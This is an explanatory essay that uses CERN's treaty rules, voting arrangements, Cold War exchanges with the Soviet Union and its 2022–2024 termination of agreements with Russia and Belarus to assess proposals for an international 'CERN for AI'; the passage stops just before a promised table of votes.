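# CERN as a Model for an International AI Body after Its Break with Russia

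## What CERN is and what people mean by "a CERN for AI"

CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, is a particle physics laboratory near Geneva, on the border between Switzerland and France. Twelve European states signed its founding treaty in 1953, and the treaty entered into force on 29 September 1954. Physicists there accelerate particles to very high energies, collide them and study what comes out. The laboratory's largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), fills a ring-shaped tunnel 27 kilometres long, and teams working on it announced the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012. Machines of this size cost more than a university or most governments could pay alone, so states fund them jointly.

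A "CERN for AI" is any proposal for a publicly funded AI laboratory that several states would share. Supporters point to CERN's record of pooling money, sharing results and keeping scientists from hostile countries working together. The last part of that record looks less secure now that CERN has ended its agreements with Russia and Belarus over Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. How much this matters for AI depends partly on CERN's rules, especially on what standing Russia had there before the break.

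### The treaty, the Council and the budget

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) gives the organisation a narrow job. Under Article II, CERN provides for collaboration in research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character" and "shall have no concern with work for military requirements". The article also requires results to be "published or otherwise made generally available". The ban on military work and the publication requirement arguably support each other, since a state has little reason to worry about what a rival learns from research that everyone can read.

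Openness has limits even at CERN. Article III allows a Member State to withhold any information if it considers the release contrary to its security. The US Department of Energy's *Co-operation Agreement* (2015) with CERN lets either side ask the other to delay disclosing an invention for up to six months, and it protects business secrets. These exceptions are small, and the four main LHC experiments still submitted about 250 papers for publication in 2025.

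The CERN Council governs the organization. Each Member State has one vote and sends two delegates, one representing its government and the other its scientists. Most decisions need only a simple majority, although according to CERN's *Our Governance* the Council aims in practice for near-unanimity. Two-thirds of all Member States must agree to approve a new research programme, appoint or dismiss the Director-General, or set the scale of contributions. Admitting a new member requires a unanimous decision. The Director-General and staff may not take instructions from any government.

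Member States' contributions to CERN are based on their national income, averaged over three years. For 2026, CERN put the total at 1,232 million Swiss francs. Germany pays 20.4% of it, the United Kingdom 15.1%, France 13.0% and Italy 9.6%. Estonia pays 0.17%, or about two million francs. Germany pays about 120 times as much as Estonia, though each country has one vote.

The states that pay most do have some protection in the Finance Committee, which advises the Council. According to the cover of CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026), the committee could recommend that document only if a simple majority of states voted in favour and those states accounted for at least 51% of all contributions. Germany, the United Kingdom, France and Italy together pay 58%, so under that rule the other 21 members could not carry a recommendation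 if all four opposed it. The Council, which made the final decision, counted only the number of states in favour.

### Levels of participation

Membership is the highest level of participation in CERN, and most countries that work with it have a lower one. CERN's *Our Member States* gives the numbers of states and observers in the table.

| Level | Current number | What it pays | What it decides | What it can lose |
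|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member State | 25 | A full share, set by national income | One vote in the Council | Its vote, through unpaid contributions; its membership, by two-thirds of all Member States |
| Associate Member State | 11 | At least a tenth of a full share | No vote; may speak in the Council, except at closed meetings | Its status, by decision of the Council |
| Observer | 4, plus 1 under suspension | No set share of the budget | No vote; may attend open Council sessions | Its seat, by resolution of the Council |
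| State with a cooperation agreement | 45 | Its own costs in joint projects | Nothing in the Council | The agreement, usually at a five-year renewal |
| Individual user | 12,406 at the end of 2024 | Nothing to the CERN budget; institutes and funding agencies pay | Nothing in the Council | Access, if the home institute's participation ends |

The CERN Council created associate status in June 2010, when it also opened full membership to states anywhere in the world. In CERN Courier's *CERN Council opens the door to greater integration* (2010), the Council's president, Michel Spiro, called the change a milestone. Cyprus's agreement, for example, which its parliament ratified in the Republic of Cyprus' *Ν. 4(IIΙ) 2026* (2026), follows CERN's standard terms for associates. Cyprus pays 10% of what it would owe as a member, subject to a minimum, and CERN will not, in principle, spend more on Cypriot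 staff and contracts than Cyprus pays in. A task force normally reviews the country every five years. Cyprus had once applied for full membership, but a CERN task force judged that its physics community and its funding needed to grow first.

The observers are Japan, the United States, the European Union and UNESCO. CERN has usually given observer status to states that helped pay for its machines, and the status of Japan and the United States relates specifically to the LHC and its upgrade. CERN has suspended the observer status of the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR), an intergovernmental laboratory in Dubna, Russia.

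CERN does most of its practical work with non-members under cooperation agreements, which observers need too. The agreement with the United States obliges both sides to use the results for non-military purposes only. It renews automatically every five years unless one side gives notice at least six months before the renewal date, and neither side has to give a reason. If the two sides disagree about what the agreement means, they can only consult each other and cannot go to a court or tribunal. The exception is intellectual property disputes, which may go to binding arbitration if both sides agree. The agreement that the Government of Latvia (2016) signed has the same renewal clause, so the clause is not specific to the United States.

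CERN calls visiting scientists users and counts them by the location of their home institutes. At the end of 2024, CERN (2025) counted 2,101 users from American institutes, more than from any Member State. Italy came closest with 1,657. China had 472, and the institute in Dubna had 305. Russia was no longer on the list, though CERN's *Annual Users Statistics 2020* (2021) had shown 1,021 users from Russian institutes.

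The United States, China and Russia have never been Member States of CERN. The United States takes part as an observer and through a cooperation agreement, while China has a cooperation agreement but no seat. When CERN announced the 2010 reform, Russia was an observer alongside the United States, Japan, India and Turkey. India and Turkey have since become Associate Member States, while Russia remained an observer and has now lost that status. Geography no longer bars any of the three powers from membership. But as a member, the United States would pay far more than Germany under a scale based on national income, and it would have one vote among 26.

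CERN provides only limited evidence about whether rival powers can work together. American, Russian and Chinese scientists have worked side by side in its experiments, which is a real achievement. But their countries were not members, and a group of mostly European states controlled the laboratory's budget, programme and admissions. CERN's history therefore doesn't show whether the United States, China and Russia could run a laboratory jointly.

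### Three purposes under one name

The comparison with AI goes back at least to 2017, when Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, made it in the New York Times. Marcus thought university labs were too small for the hard problems and company labs too focused on quick results, and he looked "with envy" at the thousands of physicists and billions of dollars at CERN. OpenAI, which then had about 50 people, seemed "tiny by comparison". He proposed an international mission to teach machines to read, with the results as a public good.

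Part of that argument no longer holds, because company laboratories have since grown enormously and are no longer too small. The other part was that some problems matter to the public but don't promise enough profit to interest a large company. Marcus repeated this point in the autumn of 2023 in a new proposal about AI safety. The 2017 proposal, Marcus recalled, had been about AI for medicine.

By then other people were also using the phrase, though not always to mean the same thing. In a course project from late 2023, Darryl Wright complained that some proposals were vague and that it was unclear whether they were meant to make AI safer or more capable. Most proposals serve one or more of three purposes.

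**Research on AI safety.** In this version, the laboratory would study how advanced AI systems fail and how to make them reliable. The legal scholar Frazier, in *Prioritizing International AI Research*, argues that an international body would do research on AI risks better than a national one, and looks to CERN for lessons. Elliot Jones, writing for the London policy institute Chatham House, says such a body might need data centres, computing power, secure long-term funding and people to manage relations with companies and governments. To study the most capable models, it would also need privileged access to them from the companies that own them. CERN doesn't have this problem because it owns its collider.

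**Training frontier models.** In this version, the states would build the most capable general-purpose AI themselves. In the milder form, a joint laboratory would develop advanced AI and distribute it among the participants while companies continued their own work. The stronger form is a monopoly. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, cites several under which only a central international institution could develop models above a certain level of training compute or risk. Such a monopoly would require someone to prevent everyone else from training similar models, which a laboratory cannot do through research.

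**AI for public goods.** This purpose is to develop AI for medicine, science or public services that is open to all, and it is the closest to what Marcus had in mind in 2017. Proposals seldom have this purpose alone. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* combines all three purposes in one institution, which would apply AI to pressing social problems, do basic research on reliability, work on hardware, and scale promising methods into cutting-edge systems. European advocates often add the goal of independence from foreign technology. Irgens and Hoos, in *The European Commission is playing with words*, want a large research centre for that reason and accuse the Commission of watering down the term "CERN for AI".

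A laboratory's purpose largely determines who could join. A laboratory for public goods gives away little by admitting a rival, because its results would be published anyway. Safety research can probably be fairly open too, although a study of how to break a model's safeguards is also useful to people who want to break them. Membership is hardest to settle for a laboratory that trains frontier models, because the same model may help a chemist and a weapons designer. The participants would have to decide who may hold the finished model and who may only use it, and they could hardly adopt CERN's rule of general publication unchanged.

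### A laboratory and an oversight body

People also invoke CERN when they want a body to govern AI, which may be asking for something CERN does not do. Its Convention confines it to building and running laboratories and to organising cooperation in research. It can refuse an experiment on its own site, and the Director-General has authority over the people who come to work there. But CERN has no power to inspect a laboratory in Chicago or Beijing, withhold its licence or forbid an experiment there that CERN considers dangerous. An inspector would also see little if every government could invoke the security exception in Article III.

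The usual model for oversight is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites and also provides technical assistance. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) presents this combination as a lesson for AI. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes the IAEA as one of the most common examples in proposals for enforcing AI rules, but warns that enforcement remains difficult when relations between states are tense. Modelling an AI body on the IAEA instead of CERN would therefore not remove the problem that Russia's war exposed.

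Writers who work through the options tend to keep the two functions apart. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho and colleagues, distinguishes four possible bodies:

- a commission that builds scientific consensus
- an organisation that sets standards and could monitor compliance
- a collaborative that develops and distributes advanced AI
- a project for safety research

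CERN resembles the last two. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry, Heim and colleagues, makes a similar distinction. It lists a joint AI "megaproject" among the ways to allocate computing power, and deals separately with ways to enforce limits on its use. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), by Haydn Belfield, treats an inspecting agency and a partnership for developing frontier AI as separate institutions. One can want both, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that several proposals borrow selectively from CERN, the IAEA and other bodies.

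People disagree about whether research or enforcement should come first. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, assumes that AI safety mainly lacks enforcement and political will, which more research would not supply. It recommends a treaty with red lines now and an inspecting body afterwards. It considers it unrealistic to expect the versions of a CERN for AI that would really improve safety, such as a pause together with a merger of all the companies. Frazier argues that regulators act on what research has established, then fund more research on what remains unclear, and that the study of risk is the neglected step. A laboratory would help if governments hold back because they do not know what to require. If they hold back because they do not want to require it, even an excellent laboratory would leave the developers outside it free to do as they liked.

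### What decides the outcome when participants fall out

How a political break affects a shared laboratory depends largely on who belongs to it, who can be removed and by what vote, what each side loses, and whether the work is dual-use (useful for both civilian and military purposes).

CERN's rules for removing a country differ sharply depending on the country's status. Expelling a Member State takes the votes of two-thirds of all Member States, currently 17 of 25, and Article XIII of the Convention allows it only for failing to fulfil obligations under the Convention. Those obligations include paying contributions and respecting the independence of the staff. They don't include refraining from attacking another country, so the Council would arguably have had to interpret the text loosely to expel a member for what Russia did. A member can leave voluntarily by giving notice, and its withdrawal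 takes effect at the end of the following financial year.

Countries below full membership have less protection. The Council may end Cyprus's associate status if the country no longer meets the criteria or seriously defaults on its obligations. The agreement mentions no special majority, and the Convention's default is a simple majority. The Convention has no article on observers, whose status rests on Council decisions. According to CERN, a Council resolution of 8 March 2022 suspended Russia's observer status. A cooperation agreement is even easier to end, since either side can let it lapse without accusing the other of anything.

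The losses from a break do not depend neatly on a country's formal status at CERN. CERN spends much of its own budget on accelerators and covers only part of the cost of the experiments, the giant detectors that record the collisions. Institutes and funding agencies from member and non-member states provide the rest, in money or equipment, under memoranda of understanding with CERN. A country without a vote may therefore have built a part that an experiment cannot easily do without, and trained the people who know how to run it. When such a country leaves, CERN has to replace both the part and the people, and the country's physicists lose access to an accelerator that has no equivalent at home.

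Dual use is a comparatively minor problem in particle physics. Accelerators, detectors and computing all have other applications, but the Higgs boson has no known military use, and a state that leaves CERN can still read the results. A state that left a laboratory training frontier AI might take a copy of the model with it, or lose access to one that its hospitals and armed forces had come to depend on.

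## CERN and the Soviet Union during the Cold War

CERN's founders set out to rebuild physics in Western Europe, with American encouragement. CERN turned down an informal Soviet approach in 1955, received its first physicists from the Soviet bloc's joint laboratory in 1960, and signed its first agreement with the Soviet state in 1967. These dates don't support the account, often given by CERN's admirers, that it brought East and West together during the Cold War. "Science for peace" became its unofficial motto, according to The Geneva Observer's *The Inside Story of How CERN Sanctioned Russia*, and T-invariant's *Why Russia has failed to maintain relations with CERN* (2024) describes 70 years of close cooperation with Soviet and then Russian physicists.

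### Why Western European states founded CERN

One reason for a joint laboratory was the cost of accelerators, and another was that many of Europe's best physicists were leaving for the United States. In June 1950 Isidor Rabi, an American Nobel laureate, persuaded a UNESCO conference in Florence to support regional research centres that governments would fund jointly. Rabi had the State Department's authorisation. As the historian John Krige explains in Physics Today (2004), European physicists took this as a sign that the United States would not obstruct a joint laboratory. They needed the reassurance because most governments still associated nuclear physics with bombs and state secrets.

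Schopper (2005), who once ran CERN, objects in *Cern's Early History Revisited* that Rabi's speech essentially summarised earlier European efforts. A founder's memoir in CERN Courier describes one of these efforts, a tour of European research centres that the founder and the French physicist Francis Perrin made early in 1950 to win support. They succeeded in Italy and Copenhagen but met a cooler reception in some other capitals.

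The United States still had its own interests in CERN. It wanted West Germany back in European science, but inside an organisation that would keep it to non-military research. It also wanted a Western Europe strong enough to resist communism. President Truman had just backed the hydrogen bomb, and with American physicists returning to weapons work, it suited the United States to have Europeans do the basic research. According to Krige's article, an open laboratory was also a good place to find out informally what foreign physicists, including Soviet ones, could do.

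These aims also explain why CERN got accelerators and no nuclear reactor. Rabi thought that because reactors were linked to atomic power, each government would protect its own dealings with Washington instead of sharing. Allied law still barred West Germans from building reactors, and Krige (2005) points out in *CERN's Early History Revisited* that the reactor the French were promoting would have shut West Germany out. The founders chose research far removed from weapons partly because recent enemies could not have joined otherwise.

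Eleven of CERN's twelve founding members came from non-communist Europe, and the twelfth, Yugoslavia, was a communist state outside the Soviet bloc. The United States encouraged the project without joining it. French communists called CERN an American scheme to take over European science, and Geneva's communist party forced a referendum against it in 1953 but lost. They exaggerated, but they had a point about CERN's political leaning. According to a Physics Today review of Krige's *American Hegemony and the Postwar Reconstruction of Science in Europe*, the book clearly establishes that CERN was created partly to make European science "apolitical, liberal, and decidedly Western-leaning".

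Frazier argues that a CERN for AI is unlikely to work, partly because CERN was founded under unique conditions. This argument is somewhat persuasive, because CERN's founders shared a powerful ally and a common adversary, while the members of a laboratory that included both the United States and China would have neither.

### The Soviet answer at Dubna

After Stalin died in 1953, the Soviet Union began to reopen its science to the world. *Socialist Internationalism and Science Diplomacy Across the Iron Curtain* (Silva Neto and Kojevnikov, 2024) describes how nuclear physicists, whose work on the bomb had earned them influence, lobbied for contact with foreign colleagues. In August 1955 a large delegation of these physicists, many of whom had only recently left secret work, attended a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva, where they met CERN's staff.

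The delegation informally proposed that the Soviet Union join CERN, and was refused. *Competing for Collaboration on Particle Accelerators in the Multipolar Cold War World* (Hof, Panoutsopoulos and Silva Neto) attributes the refusal to CERN's decision to admit no new members for at least two years. But French and Yugoslav physicists invited Poland to consider joining at about the same time, and the mixed messages made the Soviets suspect an attempt to split their bloc.

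That November Boris Vannikov, a deputy minister in the ministry responsible for Soviet nuclear weapons, proposed a separate Eastern institute. He believed the Americans had orchestrated CERN and would exploit its results. He also argued that paying for CERN's equipment would not guarantee the communist countries access to it in the event of "possible complications". An Eastern institute could instead make an agreement with CERN to exchange data and staff. Any government invited to share an AI laboratory in another country would also have to consider the risk of losing access to equipment it had helped pay for.

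The result was the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR). Its *History* dates the founding to 26 March 1956, when eleven states signed the agreement: the Soviet Union, China, Poland, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary, Romania, Bulgaria, Albania, Mongolia and North Korea. The Soviet Union had also invited India and Yugoslavia, which sent no delegates to the founding meeting. It provided the site at Dubna and, according to JINR, two working laboratories with their accelerators and staff. A new machine there would soon accelerate protons to 10 GeV (giga-electronvolts, a unit of energy), giving the East a brief lead.

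JINR was formally international, and the delegates voted to keep "Eastern" out of its name so that other states could join more easily. In practice, it also strengthened the Soviet Union's control over its allies' science. By the end of 1956, each bloc had its own laboratory and members, and the laboratories had not yet exchanged any scientists.

### The exchanges and the bargain at Serpukhov

Formal talks between CERN and JINR began in 1959, but CERN first wanted to finish its new accelerator, the 28 GeV Proton Synchrotron. Three physicists from Dubna arrived in July 1960 for six months, and two CERN researchers later went to Dubna. In this very small but useful exchange, visitors worked on accelerator design, particle detectors and theory, and those going to Dubna needed some Russian.

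The larger collaboration began because CERN wanted to use an accelerator that a Soviet state institute, separate from JINR, was building near Serpukhov, south of Moscow. It was to be the most powerful in the world. CERN signed an agreement with the Soviet atomic energy committee on 4 July 1967, and in October the accelerator reached 76 GeV, well over twice the energy of CERN's machine. According to CERN Courier's *Forty years of high-energy physics in Protvino* (2003), CERN agreed to supply a system for extracting the beam from the ring and a separator for sorting the particles by type. A joint committee supervised the programme. The agreement was to run for five years from the date the equipment first worked satisfactorily.

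Both sides benefited from the agreement. CERN's physicists could experiment at energies that no Western laboratory offered. The Soviets got advanced instruments, and their specialists learned to run them by helping to build and test them in Geneva. France made a separate agreement in 1966 and supplied a large bubble chamber, a detector that makes particle tracks visible. The chamber took more than three million pictures.

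Physics Today's *CERN‐Serpukhov Collaboration Yields Data on Particle Yields* (1969) noted that Western and Soviet scientists had never before worked together on an instrument to which both had contributed apparatus. The joint team unexpectedly found that positively charged kaons, a type of short-lived particle, became more likely to interact with protons as the energy rose. Physicists called this the Serpukhov effect, and later experiments at CERN and in the United States found it in all particles of the same broad family.

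CERN needed governments' permission to send equipment to Serpukhov because Western countries restricted exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee known as CoCom, mainly to stop the Soviets from copying technology. The shipment included 22 commercial components from six countries. The Europeans agreed, and Switzerland helped by interpreting its own rules loosely, but the United States blocked a laser and similar equipment, and the staff at Serpukhov had to find a replacement. A similar refusal would do more harm to an AI laboratory, which could hardly manage without advanced chips.

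American physicists wanted access to Serpukhov too, but their government insisted that each side send equivalent specialists and equipment. Their first documented long stay was not until 1970, when six of them spent six months at the institute. Hof and colleagues argue that rivalry between the United States and Western Europe drove much of this cooperation, since neither wanted the other to be the Soviets' only Western partner.

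The balance between CERN and the Soviet Union soon changed. An American accelerator overtook the Soviet one at Serpukhov in March 1972, and CERN was planning a 300 GeV machine that the Soviets wanted to use. A protocol negotiated in July 1975 gave them access. CERN had made financial concessions to gain access to Serpukhov in 1967, but this time it asked the Soviet side to contribute. CERN's managers had waited for the outcome of the Helsinki conference on European security before renewing the exchanges, because the foreign policy of CERN's member states would determine how much cooperation was acceptable.

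### Invasions and persecuted physicists

Soviet and allied troops invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968, two months after CERN had packed equipment for Serpukhov. The invasion made some people question the exchanges in principle, but the work continued. The joint team completed its first experiments by the end of the year, and in April 1969 Léon Van Hove, CERN's leading theorist, told American colleagues that the Europeans were satisfied with the collaboration. A planned commemoration of the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie fell through when Switzerland stopped issuing visas. Czechoslovakia belonged to JINR and not to CERN, so the CERN Council had no invaded country among its members. JINR survived one member's invasion of another, though the invader was also its host and dominant power.

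CERN's collaboration with the Soviet Union faced its hardest test over Yuri Orlov, a Soviet particle physicist who had pressed the authorities to respect human rights. They arrested him in 1977, and in 1978 a court sentenced him to seven years of forced labour. According to CERN's *Yuri Orlov*, physicists at the laboratory, including the future Nobel laureate Georges Charpak, formed a committee for Orlov, and the case put the collaboration in question.

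In the United States, more than 2,400 scientists signed pledges to restrict their cooperation. Most said they would withhold all cooperation until Moscow freed Orlov and another dissident, Anatoly Shcharansky, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *2400 U.S. Scientists Warn USSR*, though some left room for existing exchange programmes. According to an account published by the American Physical Society, the physicist Andrei Sakharov and other dissidents smuggled out a letter praising the boycott. The letter counts against the view that persecuted scientists always need open channels. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, the campaigners organised a worldwide moratorium. Physics Today (2025) compares the heated American debates of that time with those about Russian scientists since the attacks on Ukraine.

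CERN itself did not join the boycott. *The Protest that Never Was*, by Hof, Ienna and Turchetti, reports from archival records that a committee of member states' delegates considered the human rights question in 1978 and again in 1981, decided to discuss it only outside official meetings, and kept it off the Council's agenda. In December 1982 the committee recommended extending the cooperation, in view of a new accelerator planned at Serpukhov. The Council approved the extension six months later.

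This silence was a policy that helped keep politics out of CERN's cooperation, and it protected the Americans as well. CERN's staff rules had restricted political activity since 1955. In 1972 about 1,200 people at the laboratory signed an appeal against the American bombing of Vietnam. The member states' delegates would not let it go out under CERN's name, and it never reached the governments it addressed. Hof, Ienna and Turchetti conclude that CERN's managers enforced neutrality largely to protect the laboratory's relations with its Swiss hosts, its member governments and its partners in both superpowers.

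### From exchange partner to contributor

CERN and the Soviet Union agreed, shortly before the latter dissolved, to cooperate on the design of the LHC and on the new accelerator at Serpukhov. Russia became an observer at CERN in 1991. The two signed a cooperation agreement in 1993 and a new one in 2019, according to World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow* (2024). CERN Courier's *The seeds of East-West collaboration* (1999) traces Russia's place as a major partner to the 1967 agreement.

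The partnership had changed a good deal since 1967, when each side owned an accelerator worth visiting. The most important machine was now the LHC in Geneva, and Russia had helped build it without getting a vote on how it was run, which was more or less the position Vannikov had warned against in 1955. The Serpukhov institute alone supplied magnets for steering beams into and out of the LHC, circuit breakers, and parts for two of the large detectors, and its physicists took part in all four main experiments.

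### A channel between enemies or a contract between laboratories

There is good evidence that scientific exchanges kept a channel open to the Soviet Union. Gilberto Bernardini, an Italian member of CERN's scientific policy committee, regarded the Serpukhov project as more political than scientific. Yves Goldschmidt-Clermont, who oversaw the exchanges, thought they were worth at least as much diplomatically as scientifically. CERN also continued them in the 1970s, when its physicists were less interested in working at Soviet facilities and a purely scientific arrangement would probably have lapsed.

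But the form of the ties better explains why they lasted. CERN and the Soviet laboratories never had a common budget or council, so they never had to agree on anything beyond the next experiment. Either side could have stopped cooperating and still had its own accelerator. Physicists proposed something closer to a world laboratory. In 1974 Robert Wilson, director of the leading American accelerator laboratory, suggested merging his laboratory with CERN and Serpukhov under a "super-council". Governments never took this up, and according to Hof and colleagues cooperation continued through bilateral agreements. The ties also followed diplomacy more than they led it, as CERN's wait for the Helsinki conference shows.

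Limited contracts commit each side to little, which makes them easy to keep during a quarrel but also easy to end, as CERN's break with Russia after 2022 confirmed. The Cold War precedent for AI is therefore two rival laboratories that exchange researchers and run some experiments together, while each keeps its own machines. This arrangement might work for parts of AI safety research, if both sides had something to offer and could publish the results. It is not a precedent for rivals training a frontier model together, since CERN and the Soviet Union never jointly owned anything as valuable or as militarily useful.

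## CERN's break with Russia and its exception for the Dubna institute

When Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, about 1,000 scientists from Russian institutes were working at CERN, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024). Russia was then an observer without a vote. It had applied for associate membership in 2012, withdrawn the application in 2018 to seek full membership, and settled in 2019 for another five-year cooperation agreement, according to T-invariant's *Kovalchuk proposes that our scientists become a dish on the table* (2024). Andrei Seryakov, a physicist from St Petersburg who worked at CERN for ten years, told T-invariant that the obstacle was money, because members pay in cash and expect some of it back as contracts for their own industry, and CERN had no orders large enough to offer Russia.

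Because Russia had stayed outside, the Council could end the relationship by giving notice, without having to prove any breach of the Convention.

### From suspension to termination

At an extraordinary session on 8 March 2022, twelve days after the invasion, the CERN Council suspended Russia's observer status, ruled out new collaborations with Russian institutions and promised to support Ukrainian physicists (CERN Council, *Two Hundred and Sixth Session of the Council*, 2022). Work already under way continued. The Council noted that all 23 Member States had just voted at the United Nations to deplore the invasion, and that Ukraine had been an Associate Member State of CERN since 2016. It also acknowledged the many Russian scientists at CERN who rejected the war.

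On 25 March the Council took further measures, which are listed in the European Physical Society's *CERN Council takes further measures in response to the invasion of Ukraine* (2022). CERN's scientists left the scientific committees of Russian and Belarusian institutions, and scientists from those institutions left CERN's. CERN called off joint events and stopped giving newcomers from institutes in either country the contracts of association that visiting scientists need. The Council also condemned the Russian institutes that had publicly supported the invasion. It imposed similar limits on JINR, the international institute in Dubna, and CERN and JINR stopped using their observer seats on each other's governing bodies. Seryakov pointed out that the ban on newcomers affected students first.

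The Council next had to decide whether to let the agreements renew automatically in 2024 or give the required six months' notice. On 16 June 2022, it declared that it intended to end the Russian agreement when it expired in 2024, but might reconsider as the situation in Ukraine developed (CERN Council, *Decision-Making in Respect of Renewal of the International Cooperation Agreement*, 2022). It declared the same intention for Belarus, according to the European Physical Society's *CERN Council declares its intention to terminate cooperation agreements*. Seryakov was relieved because he and many others thought the war would be over in two years.

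In the summer of 2023, the CERN Council asked management for the facts it would need for a final decision on the agreements with Russia and Belarus. On 6 October it set itself a deadline of 15 December. It could not wait much longer because the agreement with Belarus expired on 27 June 2024, and CERN had to give notice by 27 December 2023. Notice to Russia could have waited until the end of May 2024.

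At the December meeting the Council decided to end both agreements. The CERN Council's *Two-Hundred-and-Fourteenth Session of the Council* (2023) gives the end dates as 27 June 2024 for Belarus and 30 November 2024 for Russia. The decision also covered the memoranda under which institutes from the two countries took part in individual experiments. The Council doesn't publish vote counts, but The Geneva Observer reported that 17 states voted in a secret ballot to end the agreements, while Hungary, Israel, Italy, Serbia, Slovakia and Switzerland abstained. France, which hosts CERN with Switzerland, voted with the majority.

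Scientists from Russian institutes kept working on the experiments for most of the 33 months between the invasion and the end of CERN's agreement with Russia. CERN could move slowly because it publishes its results and does no military work. A laboratory training frontier AI could hardly let a hostile state's employees keep access to its models for almost three years, so it would need rules for a much faster exit.

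### What sanctions required and what the Council chose

CERN's management said from the start that it would comply with applicable sanctions on Russia. By 25 March 2022, CERN had suspended all exchanges of money, materials and staff with Russia and Belarus. Sanctions also made ordinary cooperation harder everywhere. According to Physics Today, collaborations declined partly because moving money, goods and people had become so complicated.

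The CERN Council chose to end the agreements, though sanctions did not require it to. CERN complied with the sanctions for more than two years while its agreement with Russia was still in force, and it has kept its agreement with JINR, which gets most of its money from Russia.

CERN's scientists did not necessarily make these decisions. Each state's two delegates on the Council are often civil servants from its science ministry, and a Geneva ambassador told The Geneva Observer that the real discussions took place within governments. Germany had already led the way in suspending cooperation with Russian laboratories. The British theorist John Ellis, who worked at CERN for 38 years, thought the line came from the very top of the British government and that most scientists would have preferred a different decision. CERN's Convention protects the Director-General and staff from government instructions,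 but not the Council, whose delegates represent governments. An AI laboratory with the same structure would be just as exposed to its members' foreign policies, however independent its researchers were.

The Council's December resolution, which World Nuclear News quotes, applied to relations with Russian and Belarusian institutes but not to "scientists of Russian nationality affiliated with other institutes". A Russian employed by a university in Italy could therefore carry on as before. Russians who lived near Geneva but worked for an institute in St Petersburg had to find a new employer outside Russia or leave, because their right to live there depended on their connection with CERN.

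### The effects on scientists and experiments

The number of scientists from Russian and Belarusian institutes fell well before the agreements ended. The Geneva Observer, citing a confidential CERN fact sheet, puts it at about 1,000 at the start of the war and 850 in August 2023. By December it was about 500, of whom a third lived permanently in the Geneva area. A CERN spokesperson told Chemistry World (2024) that fewer than 500 users still belonged to Russian institutes and that most lived elsewhere. These counts may not be strictly comparable, because Physics Today's figure of 1,000 includes several hundred people from JINR, whom the break did not remove.

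CERN let people change their affiliation, and colleagues helped them look for jobs. A press officer told Physics Today in late 2024 that about 90 had found positions in Europe or the United States that allowed them to stay at CERN, and that a much smaller number were still looking. Joachim Mnich, then CERN's director for research and computing, said that a few dozen scientists could not or did not want to return to Russia. Some had signed statements against their government, so going home would have been dangerous.

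CERN also gave priority to people it needed. According to The Geneva Observer's sources, CERN told the Council's members that 55 of the scientists were "mission critical" for operating the LHC. The outlet also learned that CERN had identified about 100 potential "security problems", a term the outlet's sources would not explain. Some people involved in the decision feared that critics of the war would suffer reprisals at home and that its supporters would use their skills in weapons work.

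Doctoral students had the fewest options, whereas an established physicist with ten years' experience on a detector could often find a post in Europe. Roughly 100 students had to leave, and CERN let them keep their access to its data for a year, with a possible extension, so that they could finish their theses. A student in St Petersburg who had hoped to start at CERN in 2022 was unable to do so.

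Papers from the LHC experiments credit large teams, including people who built or ran the equipment, so a place on the author list is part of a physicist's professional record. In the spring of 2023 the LHC collaborations decided to leave the names of Russian institutes off their papers. Ellis feared that individual scientists might be left off too. He told The Geneva Observer that, by scientific tradition, people have a right to sign results they contributed to, and he saw "elementary scientific morality" in danger. CERN decided to treat departing Russians like anyone else who leaves an experiment, so their names stay on the experiment's papers for a year. This seems a fair compromise for the individuals, although a year of credit may seem short to a physicist who spent a decade building a detector.

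Mnich said that CERN and its partners would have to replace 2.3 million Swiss francs a year that Russia had been due to pay for running the experiments. They would also have to find 50 million francs over several years for equipment that Russia had promised for upgrades to the accelerator and detectors. The annual loss is about 0.2% of what CERN's members pay in a year, or roughly Estonia's share, and the equipment total is about 4% of one year's payments. The sums were awkward for the experiments, which have their own budgets, but too small to endanger CERN.

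Russian funds were already missing before the agreement ended. According to the CERN Council's *Two-Hundred-and-Sixteenth Session of the Council* (2024), Mnich reported in March 2024 on efforts to make up for the shortfall in the upgrades of ATLAS and CMS, the two largest detectors. At the same meeting, the Council waived Ukraine's whole 2024 contribution, and the Member States covered it in proportion to their own shares.

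Money could not immediately replace people who knew how a particular component behaved, so the experiments used the long notice period to hand over those people's work. ATLAS moved tasks and know-how to other institutes in the collaboration. The Institute of Nuclear Physics in Novosibirsk, which still had six researchers at CERN in early 2024, said a similar handover to colleagues from CERN's member states was due to finish that November. Mnich thought CERN had managed this in most cases, but said there might be exceptions "where science will suffer".

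The experiments seem to have coped with the break, judging by their later performance. In June 2024, the Council heard that the ATLAS and CMS upgrades had fallen further behind schedule and attributed the new delays to technical problems. Two years later, it congratulated the collaborations on an excellent year of data-taking, according to the CERN Council's *Two Hundred and Twenty-Eighth Session of the Council* (2026).

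Russia's institutes lost more, because they could no longer use a machine they had helped equip. They had supplied parts for the CMS detector made from more than a million brass shell casings that the Soviet Navy had stored since the Second World War. The losses might fall differently in an AI laboratory, where the departure of a partner that supplied most of the chips or electricity could stop the work. The other partners would then think harder before removing it.

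### How the Dubna institute kept its agreement

CERN kept its agreement with JINR because ending it required the votes of two-thirds of all Member States. Like the Russian agreement, it renews automatically for five years at a time. It was due to expire on 27 January 2025, so CERN had to give notice by 27 July 2024 to end it. According to T-invariant, 13 of the 23 Member States voted to do so on 20 June, three short of the 16 needed. The CERN Council's *Two-Hundred-and-Seventeenth Session of the Council* (2024) records only a decision "not to terminate" the agreement.

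The table shows this vote alongside the earlier ones. All the counts come from press reports, and the number of votes needed is calculated from the two-thirds rule.

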